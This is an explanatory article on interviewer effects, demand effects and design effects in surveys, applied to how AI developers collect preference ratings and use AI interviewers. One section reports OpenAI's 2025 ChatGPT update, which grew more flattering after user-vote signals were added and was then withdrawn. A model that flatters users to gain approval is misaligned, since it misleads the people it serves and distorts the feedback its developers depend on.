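# Interviewer effects when AI systems ask people for the preferences used to align them

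## What is an interviewer effect, and when does an AI system interview people about itself?

An interviewer effect is any change in who answers a question, or in what they answer, that comes from the interviewer rather than from the respondent's own views. Survey researchers have studied these effects in human interviewers for decades. They have recently become relevant to AI too, because companies that build AI systems use people's judgements to shape those systems, and increasingly have an AI system ask for those judgements.

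When a programmer has just fixed a fault with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the question "How is Claude doing this session?" may appear on the screen. The programmer can choose a rating or dismiss the question. According to *Data usage*, a page of the product's documentation, Anthropic records only the rating, keeps none of the conversation with it, and cannot use it to train its models. A second question may follow, asking whether Anthropic may look at the session transcript "to help us improve Claude Code". "Us" can only mean the company, but the first question refers to Claude in the third person and leaves unclear who is asking. Some users may think the assistant is asking, while others may take the question for a customer survey. It is not obvious that the two groups would give the same rating for the same work.

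### The vocabulary of survey research

*Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys* (Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) divides interviewer effects into bias and variance. Interviewer bias arises when all interviewers push answers in the same unwanted direction. Interviewer variance is the extra spread in answers caused by differences between interviewers. Most research concerns variance, because measuring bias usually requires the true answer, which researchers rarely know. This focus is awkward for studying AI interviewers. If one model with one set of instructions conducts every interview, the differences between interviewers should shrink, but any bias will affect all the transcripts in the same way, and there is no second interviewer whose results could reveal it.

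A leading follow-up question is an everyday example of an interviewer effect. An interviewer who asks "So it was useful?" is likely to get a different answer from one who asks "How was it?" In *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020) list misread questions and directive probes among the behaviours that may change what respondents do.

Social desirability bias is the shift of answers towards what respondents think others approve of. In a comparison by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, the share of people who said they were satisfied with their family was 18 percentage points higher by telephone than on the web, according to ICMA's *Social desirability bias and mode effect*. The gap alone doesn't show which group answered more truthfully. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter,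 Presser and Tourangeau (2010) asked people about their time at university and checked the answers against the university's records. Web answers were the most accurate, followed by answers to an automated telephone system and then answers to a human telephone interviewer.

Privacy is one plausible reason. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007) sets out the hypothesis that social desirability bias occurs only when respondents strongly want approval, lack privacy in answering, and have a clear idea of which answer counts as desirable. On that view, respondents who are sure that nobody will read their answers have little reason to make them look better.

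Acquiescence is the tendency to answer True, Agree or Yes more readily than False, Disagree or No. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports that polls asking whether a conspiracy theory is true count some habitual yes-sayers as believers. The question "Did the assistant understand you?" can also draw a yes out of habit. Acquiescence doesn't require an interviewer, since a paper form with the same wording can produce it.

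A demand effect is a change in participants' behaviour or answers that occurs because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. If a research team announces a study of how much time a new AI assistant saves, a volunteer who wants to help the study may remember the quick successes and forget the twenty minutes lost to a wrong answer. This motive differs from wanting to look good. A volunteer who guesses that the team is looking for faults may offer complaints instead.

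### From a judgement to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and then usually learns to imitate examples of good answers. Developers still need a way to steer it towards the answers people prefer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) outlines the common procedure. The model generates two responses to one prompt, and a human rater marks the better one. If a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, for example, the rater might choose a plain yes with a time limit over a page on food safety. Developers collect many such choices as preference data, the general name for ratings, choices and other human judgements that they use to train or steer a model.

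People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate a given response to a prompt. The first model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The reward model learns people's preferences only from the choices they recorded. If raters favoured whatever sounded agreeable, or whatever they believed their employer wanted, the scores can reflect that bias too, though how much depends on the mathematics of the reward model.

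In practice, developers combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one combination went wrong. A ChatGPT update on 25 April 2025 added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the model became noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's early assessment was that the votes and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company withdrew the update within days. The episode shows that casual feedback can change a model's behavior. It isn't evidence of interviewer effects, since users voted without being interviewed and presumably favored agreeable answers because they liked them.

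The same account describes a second way users' opinions can affect a model. Before a release, OpenAI tests the candidate on a small number of users and looks at their votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. It released the April update partly because those users seemed to like it, although some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. So a rating that never enters a training set, such as the one in Claude Code, can still influence which version is released if the people choosing between versions look at it.

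### Asker, subject and audience

The distortion to expect depends on who asks the question, whom or what it is about, and who the respondent thinks will read the answer. Even a mistaken belief about who will read the answer can change what the respondent says. These three factors differ across the four main ways developers collect preferences.

| Method | Who asks | What the question is about | Who the respondent may think will read it |
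|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers on a silent form | The developer or research team, through a page with no voice of its own | Two pieces of text | Whoever pays for or runs the rating work |
| Thumbs up or down | The company, through a button | One answer, or perhaps the whole product | The company, or nobody |
| Rating requested inside the chat | The company or the assistant, and the user may not know which | The assistant's recent work | The company, an employer, or the assistant itself |
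| Interview led by an AI | A language model on behalf of researchers | AI in general, another model, or the interviewer's own model | Researchers, and sometimes the public |

In the silent form, raters who feel kindly towards a model can't favour it when both answers come from that model, because their kindness would lift both answers equally. They can still guess what the developer prefers, so a demand effect remains possible. Ordinary users see this format as well as paid raters. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how ChatGPT asked people who had regenerated a response whether the new one was better, worse or the same, and how by May 2024 it sometimes displayed two responses and asked users to choose one.

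Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the most common feedback method that Cooper and Zafiroglu asked about. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, deliberately seeking out people who give feedback, and found that 76% had used the thumbs and 29% had written comments. Only 11.2% of those who wrote comments reported any follow-up from OpenAI.

Users are sometimes unsure what they are voting on. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, in a project with the online marketplace eBay, and found feedback tools in 32 of them. Most gave no indication of who would see the feedback or what the company would do with it. Any notice usually appeared only after the user had clicked a thumb, and in some products after the vote had been sent. The team also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.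 The users disagreed about whether the thumbs under a single generated item rated that item or the whole feature, and some doubted that product teams would read their comments. The sample is too small to show how common this confusion is, but it shows that designers and users can disagree about what is being rated even on a very simple screen.

People's beliefs about who will read their answers also affect whether they answer at all. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company does not by default train on chats from its commercial products, but a customer who clicks thumbs up or down may allow it to do so. In *Assume that “How is Claude doing this session?” is a privacy loophole*, a blogger who pays extra for privacy says they never click the thumbs in ChatGPT because OpenAI attaches a similar condition, and advises readers to ignore the Claude Code question too. Anthropic's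 documentation contradicts this assumption about the Claude Code question. One blogger's advice doesn't show how many users think the same way, but the ratings will not include the preferences of anyone who follows it.

The asker and the subject of a question are closest when the request for a rating appears inside the chat. If a chatbot ends its reply with "Did that help?", the user has good reason to think that the system being judged is asking. In third-party elicitation, a person, form or program other than that system collects the verdict. Some in-product questions fall between the two. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* explains that administrators at firms that subscribe to Claude can put short questions to their staff inside the product and read the aggregated answers. An employee who suspects that management wants to see enthusiasm for the tool has a motive to exaggerate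 that is unrelated to courtesy towards Claude.

People are sometimes willing to complain to the machine itself. When Frik and colleagues gave participants a serious or technical fault to report, some expected, or at least wanted, to tell the chatbot directly because they assumed this would allow a fuller exchange.

An AI interviewer is a language model that researchers have prompted to ask questions and choose follow-up questions in a research interview. The subject can be broad, as when Anthropic (2025) used an interviewer built on Claude to ask 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. It can also be a chat the person has just had with a language model. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers chat for 10 to 15 minutes with one of six models, without telling them which one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then interviewed each person about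 the chat. Of the 1,206 sessions that passed a quality filter, 183 concerned GPT-4o, so in those sessions GPT-4o was asking about its own performance.

The participants had no reliable way of knowing that. If courtesy towards the asker distorts a rating, the distortion should depend more on who the respondent believes is asking than on which model is actually running. Participants could also have made the opposite mistake and taken the interviewer for the chatbot they had used a few minutes before.

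Users sometimes give feedback without being asked, as when they correct a chatbot by writing "no, I meant the other file". *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a method that extracted more than 170,000 pieces of such feedback from existing conversations for use in training. These users are talking to the system they are judging and may not imagine that anyone else will read their words.

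### Candour about oneself and candour about the machine

People may be candid with a machine about themselves but not about what they think of the machine. These two kinds of candor are easy to confuse because both involve telling a computer the truth.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), which examines AI voice interviewers, concludes from decades of research on the first kind of candour that respondents may be more forthcoming on sensitive topics in automated surveys they complete alone than in interviews with a person. The natural explanation is that someone who admits to heavy drinking on a web page doesn't have to see an interviewer's disapproval. But people can disclose more without answering more honestly. The same paper cites work by Rhim and colleagues in which respondents disclosed more to more conversational chatbots but also showed slightly more social desirability bias.

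That explanation does not carry over to a rating of the machine itself. It assumes that no one is present whom the answer might embarrass or offend, but when a system asks about itself, a frank answer might offend the asker, if the respondent sees the system as someone who can be offended. A person who tells a chatbot the truth about their drinking might still give it five stars out of courtesy. Or they might feel no such courtesy and speak more freely to the chatbot than to its designer in person. The self-evaluation effect is the difference between the rating a system gets when it asks about itself and the rating it gets when someone or something else asks. Kreuter and colleagues could check what people said about their studies against university files, but there is no record of a person's true opinion of a chatbot, so researchers have to compare the ratings people give to different askers.

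The ratings in the crowdworker study show why the comparison is necessary. When the AI interviewer asked for a score from 1 to 5, the average was 4.58. A language model also graded people's free-text answers about their general impression from 1 to 3, and the average was 1.97. On a common scale from 0 to 100, these averages are about 90 and a little under 50. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to a known weakness of rating scales: people differ in leniency and may not reason much about the number they give. Courtesy towards a machine that asks for a score could also produce such a gap, as could a strict grading model. The data cannot separate these explanations because all the participants faced the same AI interviewer. To do that, the study would have needed some participants to give their score on a page with no interviewer.

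## How much do human interviewers change the answers they record?

The study of chats with six language models had a single asker. Survey organisations can send different askers to similar people and compare the answers, and they have worried for almost a century about what such comparisons show. *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey* (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2016) traces the concern to 1929, when a researcher named Rice noticed that interviewers interpreted homeless people's situation through their own frameworks. *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews what is now a large literature on why interviewers differ at each of their tasks, from finding and recruiting respondents to asking the questions and processing the answers.

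### Recruiting, reading and probing

An interviewer can change the result of a survey without changing anyone's answer. If one interviewer talks busy parents into taking part and another gives up on them, the two will report different averages even if every respondent tells the truth. Olson and colleagues report that nonresponse rates vary greatly between interviewers, partly because of how interviewers sound and how they handle the first exchange. Blom, de Leeuw and Hox (2010), in *Interviewer Effects on Nonresponse in the European Social Survey*, combined records of contact attempts with a questionnaire that interviewers filled in about their own attitudes and habits. They found that differences in how interviewers made contact and behaved on the doorstep explained part of the gap in response rates between countries.

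It is harder to say what makes a good recruiter. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more often when the interviewer shares their gender and level of education. But when researchers tested one set of predictors on four studies by the same survey organisation, few associations held from one study to the next.

Most survey organisations want their interviewers to conduct interviews in the same way. Under standardised interviewing, they are supposed to read each question as written, record the answer as given and follow up an unclear answer without suggesting a better one. Interviewers depart from these rules, especially when a question is sensitive or hard to understand. Olson and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 100 outcomes in the American National Health Interview Survey. Interviewers affected the answers more when questions were long, used difficult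 language or dealt with complex topics. Interviewers who read quickly also had larger effects than those who read slowly. In the European Social Survey, a face-to-face survey that runs every two years, interviewer effects were consistently larger among respondents with less education. This may be because people who struggle with a question rely on the interviewer for help, and interviewers help in different ways.

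Interviewers can also improve the data by clearing up a misunderstanding or pressing for a usable answer, as Ackermann-Piek and colleagues point out. A form that people fill out alone can't do either of these things.

Interviewer effects also depend on the kind of question. Stefkovics and Ligeti (2025), in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, compared roughly 30,000 measurements of interviewer influence, covering 1,004 questions from the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters were especially susceptible, as were questions late in the interview and those for which the interviewer hands over a card with the answer options. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, a study of household surveys in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and the Indian state of Rajasthan, adds open-ended questions and questions that stir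 emotion. "What do you want from AI?" is open-ended and about attitudes, so it would be among the more susceptible questions in a survey run by people.

### What respondents can see of the interviewer

Respondents may also adjust their answers to the person interviewing them. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership*, a paper on surveys in African countries, cites findings that an interviewer's headscarf can affect answers about gender equality, and that people express more discriminatory views of other ethnic groups when the interviewer is from their own. Across the wider literature, Ackermann-Piek and colleagues find that an interviewer's race or ethnicity, experience, interviewing style and social similarity to the respondent help explain interviewer effects in most studies, although the effects of any one trait are not consistent across surveys.

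The effect of an interviewer's gender is hard to isolate with live interviewers, because any two of them differ in much besides gender. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001), in *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, avoided this problem by using a web survey with no live interviewer. They randomly assigned 3,047 web users to see a photograph of a male researcher, a photograph of a female researcher or only the study's logo at several points in the questionnaire. Eight questions concerned the roles of men and women, and the team added up the answers to give a score from 8 to 24, with higher scores indicating more egalitarian views.

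People who saw the man averaged 17.77, compared with 18.09 for those who saw the logo and 18.19 for those who saw the woman. The researchers had predicted this order. The differences were statistically significant but small. The averages for the two photographs differed by 0.42 points, or about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Politeness towards a woman might explain the shift, but the researchers thought a better explanation might be that a picture of a woman simply brings women to mind. The photographs had no detectable effect on the number of embarrassing admissions about topics such as drinking, drugs and weight. Of those who saw the man, 55.3% said they had voted in the last election, compared with 49.7% of those who saw the woman. Nobody had predicted this difference, and it may be chance, since the study tested so many outcomes.

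The experiment shows that a visible trait can change opinions a little when the wording of the questions stays the same. It can't show how large the effect of a live interviewer's gender would be, because a photograph is a weak substitute for a person in the room.

### Errors that all interviewers share

Gender and accent vary from one interviewer to the next, but the mere presence of an interviewer can bias answers too.

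Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed research on surveys about topics such as illegal drugs, abortion and sexual behaviour. They concluded that misreporting is common and largely situational, depending on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report and on how researchers design the survey. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite the review for the finding that 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use. They also note that respondents in the earliest American National Election Studies overstated voter turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points. People who have never taken drugs have little reason to say they have, so false answers mostly lower the estimate of drug use instead of cancelling out.

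Interviewers don't cause all false answers, since people can lie on paper too. To isolate the interviewer's effect, researchers compare survey modes, such as telephone and web. But answers may differ between modes only because the telephone reached different people. Kreuter and colleagues guarded against this by randomly assigning recent graduates to modes, and they also checked the answers against university records. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues use the study as an example of bias common to all interviewers, because respondents claimed higher grade averages than they had earned. The study is some of the strongest evidence that survey mode affects the accuracy of answers, though it covers only one group of graduates and facts that a university keeps on record.

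Answers about opinions and personal hardships also vary with the survey mode. The Pew Research Center found that people on low incomes were much less likely to admit by telephone than on the web that they had trouble paying for food or medical care. In the same comparison, according to ICMA, the share who said that gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination was 14 points higher by telephone. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues cite a study by Chang and Krosnick in which respondents were more likely to favour government help for African Americans when an interviewer asked the question.

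In each case respondents seem to have had a fair idea of which answer a stranger would approve of. With AI, the approved opinion is harder to guess. Some respondents may think enthusiasm sounds modern and others that worry sounds responsible, so the mode could widen the spread of answers without moving the average much.

Comparing interviewers with one another would miss an error they all share. If each of them made voter turnout look 12 percentage points too high, their figures would agree and the survey would appear accurate.

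### Interviewer variance and the design effect

What researchers can measure by comparing interviewers is interviewer variance, which they usually give as an intraclass correlation, ρ. Let B be the variance between interviewers, leaving aside chance differences in whom they happened to meet, and let W be the variance among respondents who had the same interviewer. Then

ρ = B / (B + W).

If answers are scattered at random among interviewers, ρ is 0. *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects* (Schnell and Kreuter, 2005) explains that ρ is 1 when each interviewer's respondents all give the same answer and that answer differs between interviewers.

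Typical values of ρ are small. Olson and colleagues put the median below 0.02, with values ranging from 0.001 to above 0.20. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues suggest treating anything under 0.05 as low and anything over 0.10 as a reason to investigate. If half the interviewers in a survey looked like the man in the web experiment and half like the woman, and they differed in nothing else, ρ for the gender questions would be between 0.003 and 0.004, based on the published figures. The gender shown in a photograph would therefore account for only part of the typical interviewer effect.

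Interviewer effects vary widely between surveys. Beullens and Loosveldt calculated ρ for 48 questions in six rounds of the European Social Survey. The average was about 0.02 in Finland and Norway but above 0.20 in Bulgaria and Ukraine. In the Czech Republic it was 0.21 in one round, 0.04 in the next and 0.26 in the one after that. These shifts are too fast to reflect national character. A change in the agency that ran the fieldwork, or in how it trained and supervised its staff, could explain them, and Beullens and Loosveldt note that countries may have made such changes between rounds.

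Some of the variance attributed to interviewers may come from differences between the areas where they work. Interviewers tend to work close to home, so if one village is unusually religious, its interviewer's results will look unusual too. Beullens and Loosveldt adjusted for region and population density, but this removed little of the interviewer variance in the countries where it was highest. In Ukraine, it removed about a tenth. This suggests that area differences explain only a small part of the variance, though two broad variables can't capture everything that distinguishes one village from another.

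Randomly assigning respondents to interviewers deals with the problem directly. Di Maio and Fiala (2020), in *Be Wary of Those Who Ask*, did this in a large experiment in Uganda. The interviewer made little difference to the answers to many questions but accounted for over 30% of the variation in answers about political preferences. Interviewer effects can also be large on other topics. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* covers a trial of HIV self-tests in three Zambian border towns, where 16 carefully trained interviewers each held at least 60 interviews. After adjusting for differences between the study sites, differences between interviewers accounted for a sixth of the variance on average and almost a third on questions about violence and psychological ill-health.

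The effect of a given ρ depends on how many interviews each interviewer does. Suppose that k interviewers hold m interviews each, so that there are n = km interviews in all. The variance of the overall average is

B/k + W/(km).

The first term reflects the luck of which interviewers the survey hired, and the second the luck of which respondents they met. If the n answers were all independent, the variance would be (B + W)/n. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect,

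1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which is the factor by which interviewers inflate the variance of the average. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent interviews that would carry the same information.

If ρ = 0.02 and 20 interviewers do 50 interviews each, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. This nearly doubles the variance and raises the standard error by about 40%, so the 1,000 interviews give about as much information as 505 independent ones. If one interviewer does all 1,000, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98 and the effective sample size falls to about 48. More interviews by the same person would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 50.

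The same calculation for other values of ρ gives the following effective sample sizes for 1,000 interviews:

| ρ | 100 interviewers | 20 interviewers | 1 interviewer | Upper limit for 1 interviewer, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 991 | 953 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 847 | 505 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 526 | 169 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 357 | 93 | 5 | 5 |

Even the smallest value in the table halves the worth of a survey conducted by one interviewer, although the effect would be barely noticeable with 20 interviewers.

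Researchers who use survey data rarely make the correction. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 articles from 2013 that drew on the European Social Survey. Only 13 contained the word "interviewer", and none of them used it to discuss interviewer effects. Omitting the correction can distort the relationships between answers as well as the margin of error. If one interviewer tends to draw cheerful answers to every question and another gloomy ones, two unrelated opinions will appear related. In Kosovo, the average strength of the relationship between pairs of answers fell from 0.123 to 0.077 when Beullens and Loosveldt compared respondents only with others who had the same interviewer.

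### One model for every interview

Ackermann-Piek and colleagues cite advice that no interviewer should do more than 10 to 50 interviews, depending on training and experience. An AI interviewer can do thousands in a week. Anthropic's interviewer built on Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals. If that model counts as one interviewer and the intra-interviewer correlation (ρ) is 0.02, the design effect is about 26 and the effective sample size is 48.

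With one interviewer, k is 1 in the variance formula, so the variance of the average is B + W/n. More interviews shrink W/n towards zero but leave B unchanged. With twenty interviewers, the effects of a chatty one and a stern one partly offset each other, which can't happen when one person asks all the questions.

Suppose half of the respondents answer yes to a question and ρ is 0.02. The standard deviation between interviewers is then about 7 points, so one interviewer might easily get 57% where the average interviewer would get 50%. If one interviewer did 1,000 interviews and a researcher treated them as independent, the reported margin of error would be about 3 points either way. The correct margin, which allows for the interviewer's effect, would be about 14 points. With 100,000 interviews, the reported margin would shrink to a third of a point, but the correct one would still be about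 14.

Transcripts of one model's interviews can't show how much the model affected the answers. If 70% of the people it interviews say that AI has helped them at work, perhaps 70% would have told any interviewer the same, or perhaps the usual figure is 62% and this model's manner adds 8 points. The data would be the same either way. Estimating B takes many interviewers. Groves and Magilavy examined nine telephone surveys in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (1986). Most of the surveys used 30 to 40 interviewers, and the estimates of ρ were still unstable. They had to pool results over many questions and surveys to get dependable figures, which were somewhat lower than earlier research had suggested.

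The figure of 48 rests on several assumptions, and the weakest is the value of ρ. Nobody knows ρ for AI interviewers, and it could be well below or well above the 0.02 used here, which comes from human interviewers. Human interviewers differ partly because of misread questions, haste and fatigue, and a program that displays the same text every time removes those sources. But an AI interviewer that makes up its own follow-up questions has more room to influence answers than a person who keeps to a script, and the questions may be about attitudes, where human interviewers have larger effects. The Czech figures also suggest that ρ depends heavily on how an organisation runs its interviews, which is another reason to be wary of applying a human value to AI interviewers.

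The calculation also treats the model as one draw from many possible interviewers. This is natural for a person, because the agency could have hired someone else. For a model, one has to decide whether the alternatives are other models, the same model with other instructions, or the same instructions with another voice, and each choice would give a different ρ. Versions of one model might all ask in much the same way. Then ρ would be close to zero and the design effect close to 1, even if every version drew answers that were far too favourable, as with the turnout figure that every interviewer inflates by 12 points.

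Someone who cares only about this particular model may prefer not to treat it as a draw. Its influence is then a fixed bias, and an effective sample size of 48 is no longer the right description. Olson and colleagues make the equivalent point about human interviewers, saying that their fixed traits typically bias the estimates. Either way, the researcher can't tell from the transcripts how large the model's influence is.

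It is also unclear whether one model counts as exactly one interviewer. A language model's replies usually involve some randomness, so two respondents who say the same thing may get different follow-up questions. That randomness varies from interview to interview and averages out. But if the developer replaces the model halfway through a study, or if the model behaves differently in Spanish and in English, the study has in effect used more than one interviewer, and the researchers may not have recorded which respondent got which.

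The formulas also assume that an interviewer shifts everyone's answers by the same amount. If so, using a single interviewer has an advantage. A constant shift of 8 points distorts the share of people who say that AI has helped them, but it cancels when researchers compare nurses with teachers, or this year with last year, so long as the same model asked everyone in the same way. A constant shift also can't make two unrelated opinions appear linked, as differences between interviewers seem to have done in Kosovo. The advantage disappears if the shift depends on the respondent. If teachers are more eager than nurses to please the interviewer, a comparison between them will partly measure that eagerness.

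## Do participants give researchers the answers they seem to want?

Psychologists first studied participants' eagerness to please in the laboratory, where the experimenter usually hopes for a particular result and participants may try to guess it. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) reports that his team asked acquaintances for a favour and then requested five push-ups. The acquaintances usually asked "Why?", whereas similar people who had been asked to take part in a short experiment usually answered the same request with "Where?"

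Other volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were told to keep working until the experimenter came back. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. People went on for hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, and they tested whether people would do dull work on request, not whether they would give false answers.

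Orne argued that student volunteers want the study to succeed because they believe in science, so they look for its purpose and tend to behave in ways that support the hypothesis. He called such a volunteer a "good subject" and the cues they use "demand characteristics". These cues include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researchers expect a change.

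One of his experiments shows how much such cues can affect participants. Volunteers spent four hours alone in a comfortable, well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich, and none underwent sensory deprivation. Some had a red panic button and believed they were in a study of sensory deprivation, while a control group of ten had no button and knew they were controls. On tests from earlier deprivation research, 13 of 14 measures differed between the groups in the predicted direction, and six of the differences were significant at the lenient 10% level.

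Wanting to help is only one reason participants follow a cue. Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, distinguishes social demand effects, in which participants feel some pressure from the experimenter, from purely cognitive ones, in which they are working out what the task calls for. For example, a person who gets ten questions about the benefits of AI may conclude that benefits are the topic and leave out a complaint, even if they don't care what anyone thinks of them.

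Pressure to comply is hard to separate in practice from assumptions about what the task requires. Fleming and Zizzo (2014), in *A simple stress test of experimenter demand effects*, gave 64 people £3 each in café coupons and asked how many they wanted to shred. Anyone who kept a coupon shredded a blank slip instead. About a third destroyed at least one coupon, although this did not benefit the experimenters. Some may have felt pressure to shred, and others may have assumed from the setup that they were supposed to shred a few.

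Zizzo also argues that demand effects usually matter only when they push answers in the direction the hypothesis predicts. That makes sense for testing a hypothesis, but when a company wants to know how satisfied its users are, a push in either direction biases the estimate.

### Bounding the effect with open hints

Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, but Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance" in which participants hide how much they guessed and experimenters don't press them, because neither wants the data to be thrown out. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately told participants which responses they hoped for or expected, and measured how much the responses changed.

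Suppose people would give a stranger an average of 30 cents out of a dollar if they weren't thinking about pleasing the researchers. In an ordinary study, they give an average of 35 cents because something in the instructions suggests that the researchers hope for generosity. The 5-cent difference between the natural average, a, and the study average, a_L, is the latent demand effect. Nobody can observe it directly because nobody can observe a.

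The researchers therefore tell one randomly chosen group that they expect people to give more than they normally would, and another group that they expect people to give less. The two groups' averages are a₊ and a₋. If the hints work as intended, then

a₋ ≤ a ≤ a₊,

and a_L lies in the same interval. The latent demand effect can't be larger than the distance between a₊ and a₋.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that people, on average, go along with a hint rather than defy it. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having about 1,000 people make the same decision twice, the second time with a strongly worded hint. About 65% moved in the direction of the hint, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the opposite way.

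Second, the hint has to outweigh whatever the study already suggests. In the researchers' model, participants start with no idea whether the experimenter wants high or low answers. They then treat the study's own cues as informative with probability p, and as noise otherwise. They treat the open hint as informative with probability q. If the cues point to high answers and the hint to low ones, the participant's belief, on a scale from −1 (certainly low) to 1 (certainly high), becomes

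(p − q) / (1 − pq).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the hint reverses the participant's belief to −0.5, so a₋ falls below the natural answer. With q = 0.3, the belief is still about 0.24, so the participant continues to lean towards high answers and a₋ is too high to be a lower bound. The method works only if q is at least as large as p.

The team ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. About 16,000 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest from a panel representative of the American population. The 11 tasks included giving money away, investing it, reporting a result one could lie about and pressing two keys for ten minutes. Weak hints stated what the researchers expected. Strong hints began "You will do us a favor if you", followed by the action. The table shows the difference between the "more" and "less" groups, in standard deviations,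 for Mechanical Turk workers with real money at stake.

| Task | Weak hints | Strong hints |
|---|---|---|
| Returning money to a partner who trusted you with it | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Giving money to a stranger | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Making a risky investment | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Reporting a result one could lie about | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Pressing keys for a bonus | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pressing keys without a bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |
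| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.13 | 0.6 |

If ratings of a chatbot had a standard deviation of one star, an interval of 0.13 standard deviations would be about an eighth of a star wide, and an interval of 0.6 would be more than half a star wide. In the giving task with strong hints, one group gave an average of 43 cents of each dollar and the other gave 25, a difference of 18 cents.

Weak and strong hints changed people's guesses about the researchers' aim by similar amounts. So people who knew what the researchers expected changed their behaviour little until the researchers asked them to as a favour. The request may also have made people more certain of the aim, which the question about their guesses could not measure because it allowed only two answers.

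De Quidt and colleagues think the weak interval is wide enough for most studies, because an ordinary study hints at its purpose less openly than a plain statement does. Their own comparison only partly supports this judgement. Five earlier experiments varied how anonymous people were when giving money, or whether a white foreigner was in the room, and these changes reduced giving by about 21% on average. The weak hints produced a gap of 17% and the strong ones 42%. The comparison is rough because anonymity can affect generosity for reasons other than demand, but it suggests that some ordinary features of a study may matter as much as an open statement of what the researchers expect.

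### Telling respondents the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people taking political surveys give researchers the answers they seem to want, and found almost no evidence that they do. They repeated five well-known experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one experiment, people read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. In another, people chose between news stories from outlets with different political leanings.

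Before the experiment, some respondents learned nothing about its purpose, while others received a hint or the full hypothesis. In one version of the news experiment, some respondents read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and others read the opposite prediction. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated

(T₁ − C₁) − (T₀ − C₀),

where T and C are the average answers in the treatment and control groups, 1 marks respondents who received the information and 0 those who didn't. If respondents were helping to confirm the hypothesis, the result would be positive. It was close to zero throughout, apart from one borderline result in which respondents moved against the hypothesis, and that did not recur in a second survey.

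The researchers then offered some respondents 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus raised one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by 5, though the second increase was only borderline significant. The bonus didn't affect respondents recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

Inattention may explain part of this. About a third of respondents who were told nothing about the hypothesis picked the right one from a list, and stating it outright raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses this objection, and Mummolo and Peterson list inattention as one of the things that protect survey experiments from demand effects. Inattention would offer little protection in a long interview where people are following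 the conversation.

The two teams' results are compatible, partly because their weaker treatments were similar. Both told people what the researchers expected, which changed answers slightly in one project and had no detectable effect in the other. Larger shifts appeared only when researchers asked for a favour or offered payment.

The teams also measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues measured the level of an answer, such as how much people give, while Mummolo and Peterson measured whether the difference between two groups changed. If a wish to please raised support for the rally equally in both groups, it would cancel out of the formula, as a single interviewer's constant shift does. Both percentages would still be wrong.

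The respondents' task also differed in difficulty. Anyone can follow a hint to give more, but to help confirm that free-speech arguments increase tolerance, respondents have to work out which version of the article they are reading and which way that version should move their answer.

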